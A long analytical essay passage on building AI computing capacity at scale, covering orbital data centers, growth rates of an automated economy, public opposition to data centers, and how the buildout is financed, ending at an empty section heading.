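Each of the million satellites in SpaceX's constellation would generate at most 250 kilowatts, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. Together they would supply no more than 250 gigawatts, a modest amount on the ladder. If the satellites last five years, as Starlink's do, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year, compared with the roughly 28,000 satellites humanity has launched since 1957. Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all opposed SpaceX's application, and the objections included collisions and failed disposal of old satellites.

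A satellite orbiting above the line between day and night can stay in almost constant sun, where a panel collects three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that one megawatt of computing would need 5,640 square meters of panel. That is about 177 watts per square meter, more than four times Binder's yield. Computing in orbit would also avoid the heat limit, because its waste heat would go into space instead of the atmosphere.

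### Can a satellite stay cool?

The best-known objection to orbital data centers is that that heat is hard to get rid of. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite can only radiate it from large panels. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so raising a radiator from 350 to 385 kelvin (77 to 112°C) cuts the area needed by about a third. However, the chips have to run hotter than the radiator.

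Estimates of the radiator area a satellite needs vary widely. The consulting firm BCG expects a 100-kilowatt satellite to need about 400 square meters, and Turyshev's base case implies 250 square meters. SpaceX's Starmind has 110 square meters for up to 250 kilowatts. If both sides radiate well and Earth's warmth adds nothing, its radiators could release about 170 kilowatts at 77°C, and would have to reach about 113°C to release the full 250. Turyshev considers even 77°C hot for the processors the radiators cool. SpaceX may have a better design, or may not intend to run the chips at peak power for long.

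Forethought finds cooling data centers in space manageable. It estimates that carbon-fiber radiators could reject 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, against 13 for those on the International Space Station, and would make up 2 to 5 percent of a data center's cost. A reader of *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* pointed out that the calculation had left out most of the heat arriving from the Earth. The correction lowered the output of one design by about 8 percent, which hardly changes the conclusion. The larger uncertainty is that nobody has flown such radiators at this scale.

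*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips out instead. Each chip would sit between solar cells in front and a radiator behind, so its heat would travel only a short distance and the satellite would need no separate radiator. This would save weight, but the distance between chips would make it harder to use them together on one large model.

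### Launch costs

The main problem is getting the equipment into orbit cheaply. Turyshev estimates that an orbital data center would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, it could match the cost of infrastructure on the ground only if building and launching the spacecraft together cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The list price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is about $3,400 per kilogram.

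Forethought uses a lower present launch cost of $1,500 per kilogram. It calculates that orbital solar power would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth if launch fell to about $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than any source on the ground at $50. These thresholds cover only launch, so at the bottom of Turyshev's range, a launch cost of $250 would leave no money for the satellite. Both estimates depend on Starship, SpaceX's large new rocket, becoming as reliably reusable as Falcon. BCG expects launch costs to fall to perhaps $100 per kilogram. At that price, launching a one-gigawatt system weighing 40,000 tons would cost $4 billion, which would be affordable compared with the $12 billion to $14 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment on the ground.

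Amanda Peterson Corio, who runs energy for Google's data centers, was much more pessimistic, saying that data centers in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. Launch costs seem too low to explain that. Even at Falcon 9's list price, putting 40,000 tons in orbit would cost about $136 billion, or three times the price of a gigawatt on the ground. The rest would have to come from building and replacing the satellites. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, though, expects orbital data centers to be fairly normal in about a decade, as Fortune reported.

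Patel argues that cheap launches might still not help much while chips are scarce. He expects that testing a chip on the ground, packing it into a satellite and launching it would take about six extra months. On Epoch AI's figures, leaving a gigawatt of chips idle for that long costs their owner about $3 billion. Electricity for a gigawatt on Earth costs about $0.6 billion a year, so the delay would cost as much as free power would save in five years.

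Repairs add to the disadvantage. Patel says that about 15 percent of Nvidia's Blackwell chips have to be removed from the rack after installation, sometimes just to be plugged back in, which nobody can do in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year and that an operator would have to buy about 40 percent more launches and supporting hardware to compensate. It expects orbital data centers to remain marginal before 2030 but thinks they could host much of the new computing capacity added in the 2030s.

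Politics is a better reason to put data centers in orbit soon. Corio sees permits, not power, as the bottleneck on the ground, and American voters approved dozens of local restrictions on data centers in November 2026, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. SpaceX got permission for its million satellites ten months after applying. A company that can't find a town willing to host its data center might pay more to put it in orbit.

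### How far could orbit replace land?

Musk has predicted that within five years SpaceX will launch more AI capacity each year than the total then running on Earth (Ma, 2026, *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth*). He thinks this would take about 10,000 launches a year, compared with SpaceX's record of 165 in 2025. If each Starship carried 100 tons, 10,000 launches would deliver a million tons, or 25 gigawatts at Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt. BCG's figures imply satellites half as heavy, which would double the capacity to 50 gigawatts. The Earth could have more than 180 gigawatts of AI by the end of 2028, so launching more than that in a year would require much lighter satellites or many more than 10,000 launches.

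Upkeep would take a large share of those launches. Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* reports Turyshev's later estimate that one orbital gigawatt would need 12,000 tons of replacement cargo a year, or 2.3 Starship flights a week. At that rate, maintaining a terawatt would take about 330 flights a day.

At 18 terawatts the satellites would weigh about 720 million tons. Musk has mentioned as many as 30,000 launches a year. At that rate, launching them all would take 240 years, not counting replacements. Satellites could therefore replace facilities on land at the upper levels only if factories on the Moon or elsewhere in space made most of them.

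## How fast could an automated economy build it?

Dylan Patel forecasts that the world will add roughly 70 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2028. At that pace, even if chips never wore out, going from 100 gigawatts to one terawatt would take 13 years, and reaching the 6,000 terawatts that would cover all land would take about 86,000 years. Because chips do wear out, adding 70 gigawatts a year would never get the world to even one terawatt, so the upper levels of the ladder depend on compounding growth.

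Compounding growth is easiest to measure in doublings. Growing from 100 gigawatts to a larger capacity X takes log₂(X ÷ 100 gigawatts) doublings. The times in the table are extrapolations that ignore wear.

| From 100 gigawatts to | Doublings | Adding 70 gigawatts a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terawatt | 3.3 | 13 years | 3 years | 10 years |
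| 18 terawatts | 7.5 | 260 years | 7 years | 22 years |
| 100 terawatts | 10 | 1,400 years | 10 years | 30 years |
| 6,000 terawatts | 16 | 86,000 years | 16 years | 48 years |

AI capacity is now growing at close to the faster of these two rates. On Dylan Patel's figures, it will grow from about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 110 a year later. But AI companies are growing this fast by taking a larger share of the world's chips, electricians and savings every year, and those shares can't keep doubling. At present prices, 15 terawatts would cost its owners as much each year as the whole world produces. For this growth to continue somewhere above a terawatt, the rest of the economy, which now takes decades to double, would have to start doubling quickly too.

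### The Von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that reinvests everything it makes. An example with two industries is enough to show how the calculation works.

Suppose an economy consists of machine shops and steel mills, and both use the same kind of machine. In a shop, one machine builds one new machine a year out of 10 tons of steel. In a mill, one machine makes 20 tons of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With 300 machines, the best arrangement is to have 100 in the mills and 200 in the shops:

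100 × 20 tons = 2,000 tons of steel

2,000 tons ÷ 10 tons = 200 new machines

(200 new − 30 worn out) ÷ 300 = 0.57 per year

With more machines in the shops, some would run out of steel, and with more in the mills, steel would pile up. So 0.57 is the Von Neumann growth rate. If new machines start work as soon as they are finished, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by this rate, or 0.693 ÷ 0.57 = about 1.2 years.

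With hundreds of industries the same bookkeeping becomes an equation between lists:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x lists the output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. A records what each industry uses up from every other per dollar of output, D what it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and K how much equipment it holds. Only one value of g solves the equation with positive output in every industry, and that value is the maximum growth rate.

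### Binder's estimate

The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to the United States. Damon Binder combined the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 398 industries buy from one another, with federal data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast that equipment wears out. He then replaced the workers in the model with two new industries.

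One of these industries makes robots. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000, about as much as a car, and works around the clock. If it earned $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The other industry runs data centers. An eight-chip server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power equipment. If Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, the server could replace about 130 workers. At Binder's assumed pay of $70,000 each, those workers earn more than $9 million a year in total.

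If factories run the same hours as they do today, this economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year, doubling every 1.2 years. That growth doesn't depend much on cheap robots. When Binder assumes that robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. Machines that make machines matter far more, which is why machinery's share of output rises from about 1 percent today to 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy.

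Data centers make up only 0.5 percent of an economy that grows as fast as possible, which is mostly construction sites, foundries and machine shops. Covering the Earth with computation would be one way to use the output of that growth.

The table shows the doubling time in months as Binder adds each complication. He expects a robot economy's doubling time to lie between the values in the last two columns.

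| Assumptions, added in turn | Present operating hours | Staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel become more expensive | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction takes time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

All these figures assume that machines can do every job in the supply chain. A forum user who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, and Binder doesn't claim to know when full automation will arrive.

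Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an essay for a general audience, that automation needn't be quite complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. That is enough for the lower levels of the ladder. But 6,000 terawatts is about 1,650 times the world's present electricity use, so by then no more than one task in 1,650 could still require people. Binder expects the machine economy to have automated the last tasks long before that.

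Many economists expect much slower growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that such an estimate essentially holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level, which is already out of date. A better reason for low forecasts is that as long as many tasks remain unautomated, they limit output, so making the other tasks nearly free raises the total only a little. The disagreement between these economists and Binder, who calculates fast growth, is mostly about how soon only a few unautomated tasks will remain.

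### Depletion, delays and consumption

Miners dig the best deposits first, so each ton of metal takes more equipment to mine as the economy grows. For copper and nickel, Binder estimates that mines would need two to three times as much equipment per ton over the first several doublings. But metal mining is such a small part of the economy that this lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Switching the economy entirely to electricity, at costs expected for 2030, would lower the growth rate with factories staffed around the clock from 0.79 to 0.50 using nuclear power, or to 0.45 using solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is probably too high, because four hours of storage would not power a data center through the night.

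The table above assumes only that mining and fuel costs double. Starting from the solar figure instead, and reducing it for delays and consumption in the same proportions as Binder does, gives a doubling time of nearly two years if the economy reinvests everything and about three and a half if people consume part of the output. The world's stock of solar panels has recently doubled in about three years without help from robots. It would be extraordinary for a whole economy to double that fast, but going from today's electricity supply to 6,000 terawatts would still take around 40 years.

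Construction delays tie up capital throughout the economy, as they do in chipmaking. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes the effect with a single-industry model. If k is the growth rate without delays and T is the delay in years, then the actual growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gT)

With k at 0.79, the economy doubles every 0.9 years without delays, every 1.9 years with a two-year delay and every 2.9 years with a five-year delay. Binder's main estimate uses a six-month delay for buildings. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

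The largest correction is for consumption, and it is also the least certain. Binder uses a standard formula from economics:

growth rate = (maximum rate − discount rate) ÷ θ

The discount rate measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2. At 1.5, people with no impatience would reinvest two-thirds of output. But the formula describes a single planner, and competitors may save more than any planner would choose. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything. If one did so and the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years.

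### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. In the two-industry example, suppose 250 of the 300 machines start in steel mills and can't move. The 50 machines in the shops can build only 50 new ones in the first year, while 30 wear out. If every new machine goes to the shops, the mix is right after 2.3 years, when the total number of machines has just doubled. The next doubling takes 1.2 years.

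Binder finds a similar pattern in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which models the change industry by industry. He holds consumption at or above its present level, so that nobody gets poorer, and measures the economy's size by energy output because energy is the slowest essential industry to expand. With half of output reinvested and a construction delay of six months, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. Even with full reinvestment and no delays, the first doubling takes 2.4 years.

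Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of that is housing and shops, which people are using and contain little that a factory needs. The supply of robots doesn't limit the speed of construction, since their number passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

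In the model, the way to get the most data centers over a long enough period is to build almost none beyond what the factories need, grow the industrial base at full speed, and switch to data centers near the end. Real developers can't do this, because they need AI now to make the robots work, and a company that waited 15 years would lose its customers. But the result suggests that factories and power plants might fill up the land before data centers do.

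The early levels require little growth. A terawatt is 28 percent of the world's present electricity, so AI could reach that level by outbidding other users. Reaching 6,000 terawatts would take almost 11 doublings of the electricity supply. If the first two took 4.3 and 2.3 years, and each later one took 20 months, as Binder expects when an economy reinvests half its output, the buildout would take about 21 years. That is close to Casey Handmer's guess of 20, but the count starts only once machines can do all the work. The calculation also applies American data to the whole world and ignores overheating, which would probably stop the buildout earlier.

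Demand could run out sooner than land. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use grew in proportion, it would reach roughly 190 terawatts. Ordinary human wants could therefore push the economy past the ladder's fifth level, and perhaps well past it, since cheap production would create new wants such as custom-built mansions. The remaining growth of about 30-fold would have to come from demand for computing itself or from rivalry.

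Weak demand also slows the start less than one might expect. In a simplified version of his model, Binder lets a group of investors put a fixed share of GDP into a separate, fully automated sector. Total output doubles in five years if they invest 13 percent, about what the United States now spends on physical capital, and in about twelve years if they invest only 0.1 percent.

### Older methods grow faster

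Binder calculates from US government input-output tables that the Von Neumann growth rate, which measures how fast American factories could copy themselves, has more than halved since 1947. Companies spent those decades replacing expensive workers with machines. A steel mill that once employed fifty people might now employ five, but it needs more equipment for each ton of steel. Once robots make labor cheap again, the older kind of mill is the better investment.

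Binder tests this by modeling five islands, each of which makes goods with the methods of a different year between 1947 and 2017. All of them get their robots and computers from 2017. They trade only goods that have stayed similar enough to compare across years, such as aluminum and electricity, which limits trade to 97 of the 398 industries. A computer then finds the cheapest source of each good. Much of the heavy industry goes to the islands with the oldest methods.

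Binder also looks for savings in modern methods. An economy without human workers needs no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. It should build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine designed to last 30 years would spend nearly all its life as a negligible part of a much larger economy. Combining all this, he arrives at a central estimate of four to eight months for the doubling time.

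The slow end of that range has better support. Trading only goods that the tables measure in physical units, and removing only what human workers require, gives a doubling time of about seven months. The faster figures depend on how flimsy engineers can make a machine, and Binder says he isn't sure his limits are achievable. Nobody can check the result directly against history, because every economy so far has needed workers. The best evidence for the method is that Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output tables, used them in 1945 to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percent.

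### Energy payback time

A power system's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy that went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy running on such panels can't grow faster than they reproduce, so its growth rate has a ceiling:

g ≤ 1 ÷ payback time

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, and most of their material serves to make them last 25 years outdoors. Binder's plastic film, designed to last one year, weighs only about 100 grams per square meter.

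Including batteries and 1,000 kilometers of power lines, the system takes 0.90 megajoules of energy to build for every watt it supplies. Nearly two-thirds of this goes into cables, converters and pylons. One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is

0.90 ÷ 0.0864 = 10.4 days

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. A smelter spreads that energy over decades of output when growth is slow, but when growth is fast, most smelters are new and have made very little, so each ton of aluminum accounts for more of the energy. Binder estimates that this adds 154g days to the payback time, where g is the growth rate per day. Solving g = 1 ÷ (10.4 + 154g) gives 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Processing and construction delays raise this to 16 days, and slow transport could raise it to about a month.

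Several parts of the design don't exist at scale. The film needs two layers of perovskite that together turn 25 percent of sunlight into electricity and survive a year outdoors. The iron-air batteries need a catalyst that engineers have tested for only hundreds of hours. Robots have to do all the mining, manufacturing and installation. Binder used Anthropic's Claude to work out much of the design and the size of the factories. Some of the assumptions are bold. One is that the delivery trucks recover the energy used to build them in one-nineteenth of the time the present trucking industry takes.

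Even if all of this worked, it would show only that energy doesn't rule out doubling in weeks. In Binder's model of current factories, with the equipment that serves human workers removed, making energy free cuts the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. For the whole economy to double in weeks, every essential industry would need a redesign as drastic as the one he proposes for solar power, and he concedes that robots and chips could be harder to redesign because of their long supply chains.

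### A second estimate, and how far it agrees

Davidson and Hadshar estimated a similar starting speed a year earlier in Forethought's research note on the industrial explosion. Once factories need no human workers, they expect the number of robots to double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The paper's main method compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The paper's second estimate, a check on the first, starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. The robots would also have to build new factories, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, but AI would shorten it again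 by replacing the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Forethought note credits him and a colleague with suggesting its main method. The two estimates differ more on the tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect before robots take over, while AI directs human workers. A summary of their work puts this gain "within a few years". It would amount to 3.3 doublings before robots contributed anything.

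The largest part of that estimate is a threefold gain from better-run firms, which is probably too high, judging by Binder's data. He reports that plants at the 90th percentile of a typical manufacturing industry produce about 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of that gap. Workers who produce ten times as much also need far more steel, power and machines, and in his transition model energy output takes years to double.

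Davidson and Hadshar also let the technology improve, which Binder mostly doesn't. They expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, the three after that take nine months, and all 16 doublings on the ladder finish within six years. Nothing in this calculation limits how fast the robots can double, so Davidson and Hadshar take a limit from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They warn that one type of equipment improving more slowly than the rest could delay everything.

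### Permits and public opposition

For his fastest construction times, Binder assumes that builders never wait for permits, but American voters are moving toward more restrictions. On November 3, 2026, people in ten states voted on more than 40 local measures about data centers, including limits on facility size, requirements for public hearings and complete bans (Javaid 2026, *From data centers to abortion*).

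Nearly all of the ballot measures on data centers passed. The Straits Times' *US midterms* cites a count of 45 measures, while The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 and finds that at least 33 places voted to keep data centers out. One measure in Kansas places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it.

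The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 800 people. Residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large projects, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). The vote is poor evidence that they like data centers, because the measure would not have stopped the one already under construction, and a councilman feared that passing it would lead the developer to take its site, and the tax revenue, out of the city.

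Opposition goes well beyond these towns. In a September poll reported by The Straits Times, 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, wants an immediate moratorium until the state has stricter rules. Texas has the Abilene data center, and Elon Musk plans to build Terafab there.

PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $156 billion for all of 2025. The figures come from the monitoring project Data Center Watch, which found 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). At $44 billion per gigawatt, the two quarters together come to about 4.5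 gigawatts. The world is on course to add around 30 gigawatts in 2026, so the opposition is a serious nuisance for developers but hasn't stopped the boom. Many of the projects will go ahead later or somewhere else.

Delay alone would not prevent an industrial explosion. In the single-industry formula, the economy still doubles about every three years even if every project has to wait five years. A ban could do more, but only if it applied nearly everywhere. Binder argues that if one state bans the robots, the factories will go to the next state, and if one country bans them, another will become vastly richer within a few years. A Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, suggests that authoritarian governments might have an advantage here. They would certainly find it easier to ignore a vote like the one in Kansas.

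This argument works only if developers can build somewhere else. Solar farms for 100 terawatts would need about 5 percent of the world's land, so developers could avoid every town that opposed them. To cover all the world's land, they would have to buy out or overrule everyone who objected.

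## Who pays for the buildout, and who loses if revenue falls short?

Binder's robot economy would pay for its growth by reinvesting what it made, but today's data center builders increasingly need money from outsiders, who have begun to worry about local bans and permits. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could affect 45 percent of planned American capacity, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Lenders now prefer projects that are nearly finished and want higher interest on the rest, a strategist at the bank SMBC said in KSL's *Private credit roundup*.

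### From cash to borrowing

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services. They don't have to repay that money to anyone, so if a data center earns too little, the company's shareholders take the loss and the company stays in business.

In 2026 profits stopped covering the cost of the buildout. Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend over $800 billion this year, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*. In the twelve months to June they generated $644 billion in cash after paying dividends. The gap of more than $150 billion is approximate because the two periods don't match. S&P Global Ratings expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to spend more than their operations bring in during 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a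 recovery until 2029.

Some of them are much closer to that point than others. According to figures the research firm GlobalData gave IT-Online, Amazon's spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $61.8 billion. Alphabet had a deficit of $4.8 billion, compared with a surplus of $48.7 billion a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta still had money left over, but less than before.

Bonds fill much of the gap. A company promises to repay its bonds from all its income, so Alphabet's lenders lose money only if Alphabet itself fails. JPMorgan forecasts that companies will sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds (which rating agencies consider fairly safe) for AI in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, Bloomberg reported. It also expects $65 billion of riskier debt and about $30 billion of securitized debt, which gives investors a share of the rent from particular data centers. Together, these sales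 equal almost 40 percent of the capex JPMorgan forecasts for 2027, though companies usually raise the money about a year before they spend it.

JPMorgan expects $2.9 trillion of the $7 trillion cost of its 2027–2031 buildout to come from equity, mostly the companies' own cash flow. That leaves about $4 trillion for lenders. Goldman Sachs forecasts $440 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2027, plus $300 billion of borrowing for individual projects. Bank of America expects total borrowing of $685 billion that year, including private loans, followed by a 23 percent fall in 2028.

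Lenders can probably supply this for a while. In August JPMorgan estimated that the hyperscalers could sell another $1.7 trillion of high-grade bonds before investors worried about holding too much debt from so few companies, according to ANI's *AI infrastructure funding has room to grow*. That is nearly four years of borrowing at the 2027 rate. But Barclays calculates that the extra interest investors demand on risky AI debt has risen by more than half in six months, according to The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom*. Meta and Alphabet pay only modestly more to borrow than they did.

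### Leases and other promises

Moody's puts the five hyperscalers' adjusted debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026. That figure leaves out most of their $2.8 trillion in commitments, which equal more than four years of the cash they generate after dividends. About $1 trillion of the commitments is rent on data centers whose leases haven't started.

With a lease, the hyperscaler promises to rent a data center for many years, and a property developer uses that promise to get a construction loan. The hyperscaler gets the building without borrowing, but it still owes the rent if demand disappoints. If it can't pay, the developer and its lenders are left with an empty building. *AI投資掏空自由現金流*, by 莊, reports that Moody's considers these leases effectively debt.

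Weaker companies rely on such promises too. Moody's rates Oracle Baa2, two steps above junk, with a negative outlook. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its 2026 financial year.

### One loan, from retirement savings to chips

A developer such as Anthropic has no decades-old advertising business to borrow against, so its lenders want other protection. Many of them are private credit lenders, investment funds and insurers that lend directly and usually keep the loan rather than sell it on a public market. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone led a $35 billion deal to supply Anthropic with chips. Apollo (2026) called it the largest private financing ever.

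The money starts with savers who buy retirement products from Athene, an insurer owned by Apollo. Athene invests what they pay in, and it and other lenders lent money to a special-purpose company that exists only to own AI chips. If that company fails, its lenders can claim the chips but not Apollo's other property. The company buys racks of TPUs, AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The cloud company Fluidstack runs the sites that house them, according to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*. Anthropic gets more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, and its rent repays the lenders.

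The table combines the terms in 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, with those in The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Who supplied it | Does Broadcom guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Athene and other institutions | Yes |
| B notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Investors willing to take more risk | No |
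| Equity | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | Atlas, a unit of Apollo | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, the special-purpose company sells the chips, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the A notes. According to Broadcom's quarterly report, this liability is limited to $29 billion, and Broadcom has other options, such as taking over the lease.

Suppose the rent repays every layer evenly over five years and Anthropic defaults after two. The A notes still have $18 billion outstanding and the B notes $2.7 billion. If the used chips sell for 30 percent of their original price, they bring in about $10.5 billion. All of that goes to the A noteholders, and Broadcom pays them the missing $7.5 billion. The B noteholders lose their remaining $2.7 billion and Atlas loses its stake. If the chips instead sell for 60 percent, every lender gets its money back.

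So most of the lenders are relying on Broadcom's guarantee. It lowers the interest rate on the A2 notes by at most 2.75 percentage points, the gap between their rate and that of the B notes, which saves up to $660 million a year. Broadcom accepts the risk because it sells the chips. Meta used a similar guarantee for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, which let the project borrow at about the same rate as Meta itself.

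In October, Broadcom arranged a second deal for Anthropic, worth $63 billion, with Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley. It was harder to close than the first. According to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, some banks considered leaving because of rising interest rates and trouble at other AI companies, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent a weekend on the phone offering them higher rates and wider guarantees. Broadcom's new guarantee covers up to about $43 billion.

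If the two guarantees are separate, Broadcom could owe $72 billion, three times the cash it held in August, according to International Business Times' *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop*. It could probably survive that, because its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in one quarter this spring and the liability shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. But Broadcom wants to supply over 20 gigawatts this way by 2028. If it guaranteed all of that on the terms of the first deal, its liability could approach $580 billion before repayments, and the guarantee would be worth much less to lenders.

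### Selling shares

A company never has to repay the money it raises by selling shares, so shares are its safest source of funding, but the investors who buy them take the most risk. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and its banks then sold extra shares, bringing the total to $85.7 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It was the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history, and the proceeds would cover almost exactly one year of the company's planned capital spending. Alphabet launched an $85 billion share sale around the same time.

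Anthropic raised a record $81 billion in its November IPO and sold another $26 billion of shares privately. About half of the institutions that wanted shares got none. The company now has about $230 billion in cash and doesn't expect to sell more shares in the foreseeable future, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

Demand for shares can change quickly, though. In early October prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. By mid-November most estimates were between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A company that had to sell the same shares at the November valuation would have raised over a third less than at $2 trillion.

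Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, buy shares as well. Abu Dhabi's MGX was already an investor in OpenAI in 2025. These funds can wait longer for a return than most private investors, but if they lose money, their countries have less to spend.

### What the developers have promised to spend

Anthropic's revenue between July and September 2026 was $17 billion, 47 percent more than in the previous quarter. It had an operating loss of $567 million, but this included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching program. Without the charge it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even though it had run short of computing capacity and bought $5 billion worth at high short-term prices.

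The same filing lists about $895 billion of future commitments, almost all for computing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* gives the largest: $161 billion for leases on Broadcom equipment, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX and $110 billion to Amazon. Anthropic also plans to spend at least $145 billion more on chips from Google and AMD. The $895 billion excludes this spending because those contracts don't fix an amount.

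The commitments are 13 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, but the payments stretch to 2045. About $70 billion is due within a year of September, and Anthropic has more than three times that in cash. The other $825 billion would be less than $50 billion a year if spread evenly until 2045, which present revenue would cover. If it were all due in the five years after that first year, it would be $165 billion a year, almost two and a half times present revenue. Many of the contracts are for chips, so a large part is probably due early.

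Anthropic could escape some of these payments. Its original contract with SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, lets either side leave with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital. This exit clause protects Anthropic in a slump, but means SpaceX can't count on the money when it borrows to build.

OpenAI has promised more relative to its income. By late 2025 it had made $1.4 trillion of commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, and expected to lose $74 billion in 2028 on revenue of around $100 billion. Its sales have since grown quickly, and in October 2026 it told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and may go public in 2027.

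### Suppliers that fund their own customers

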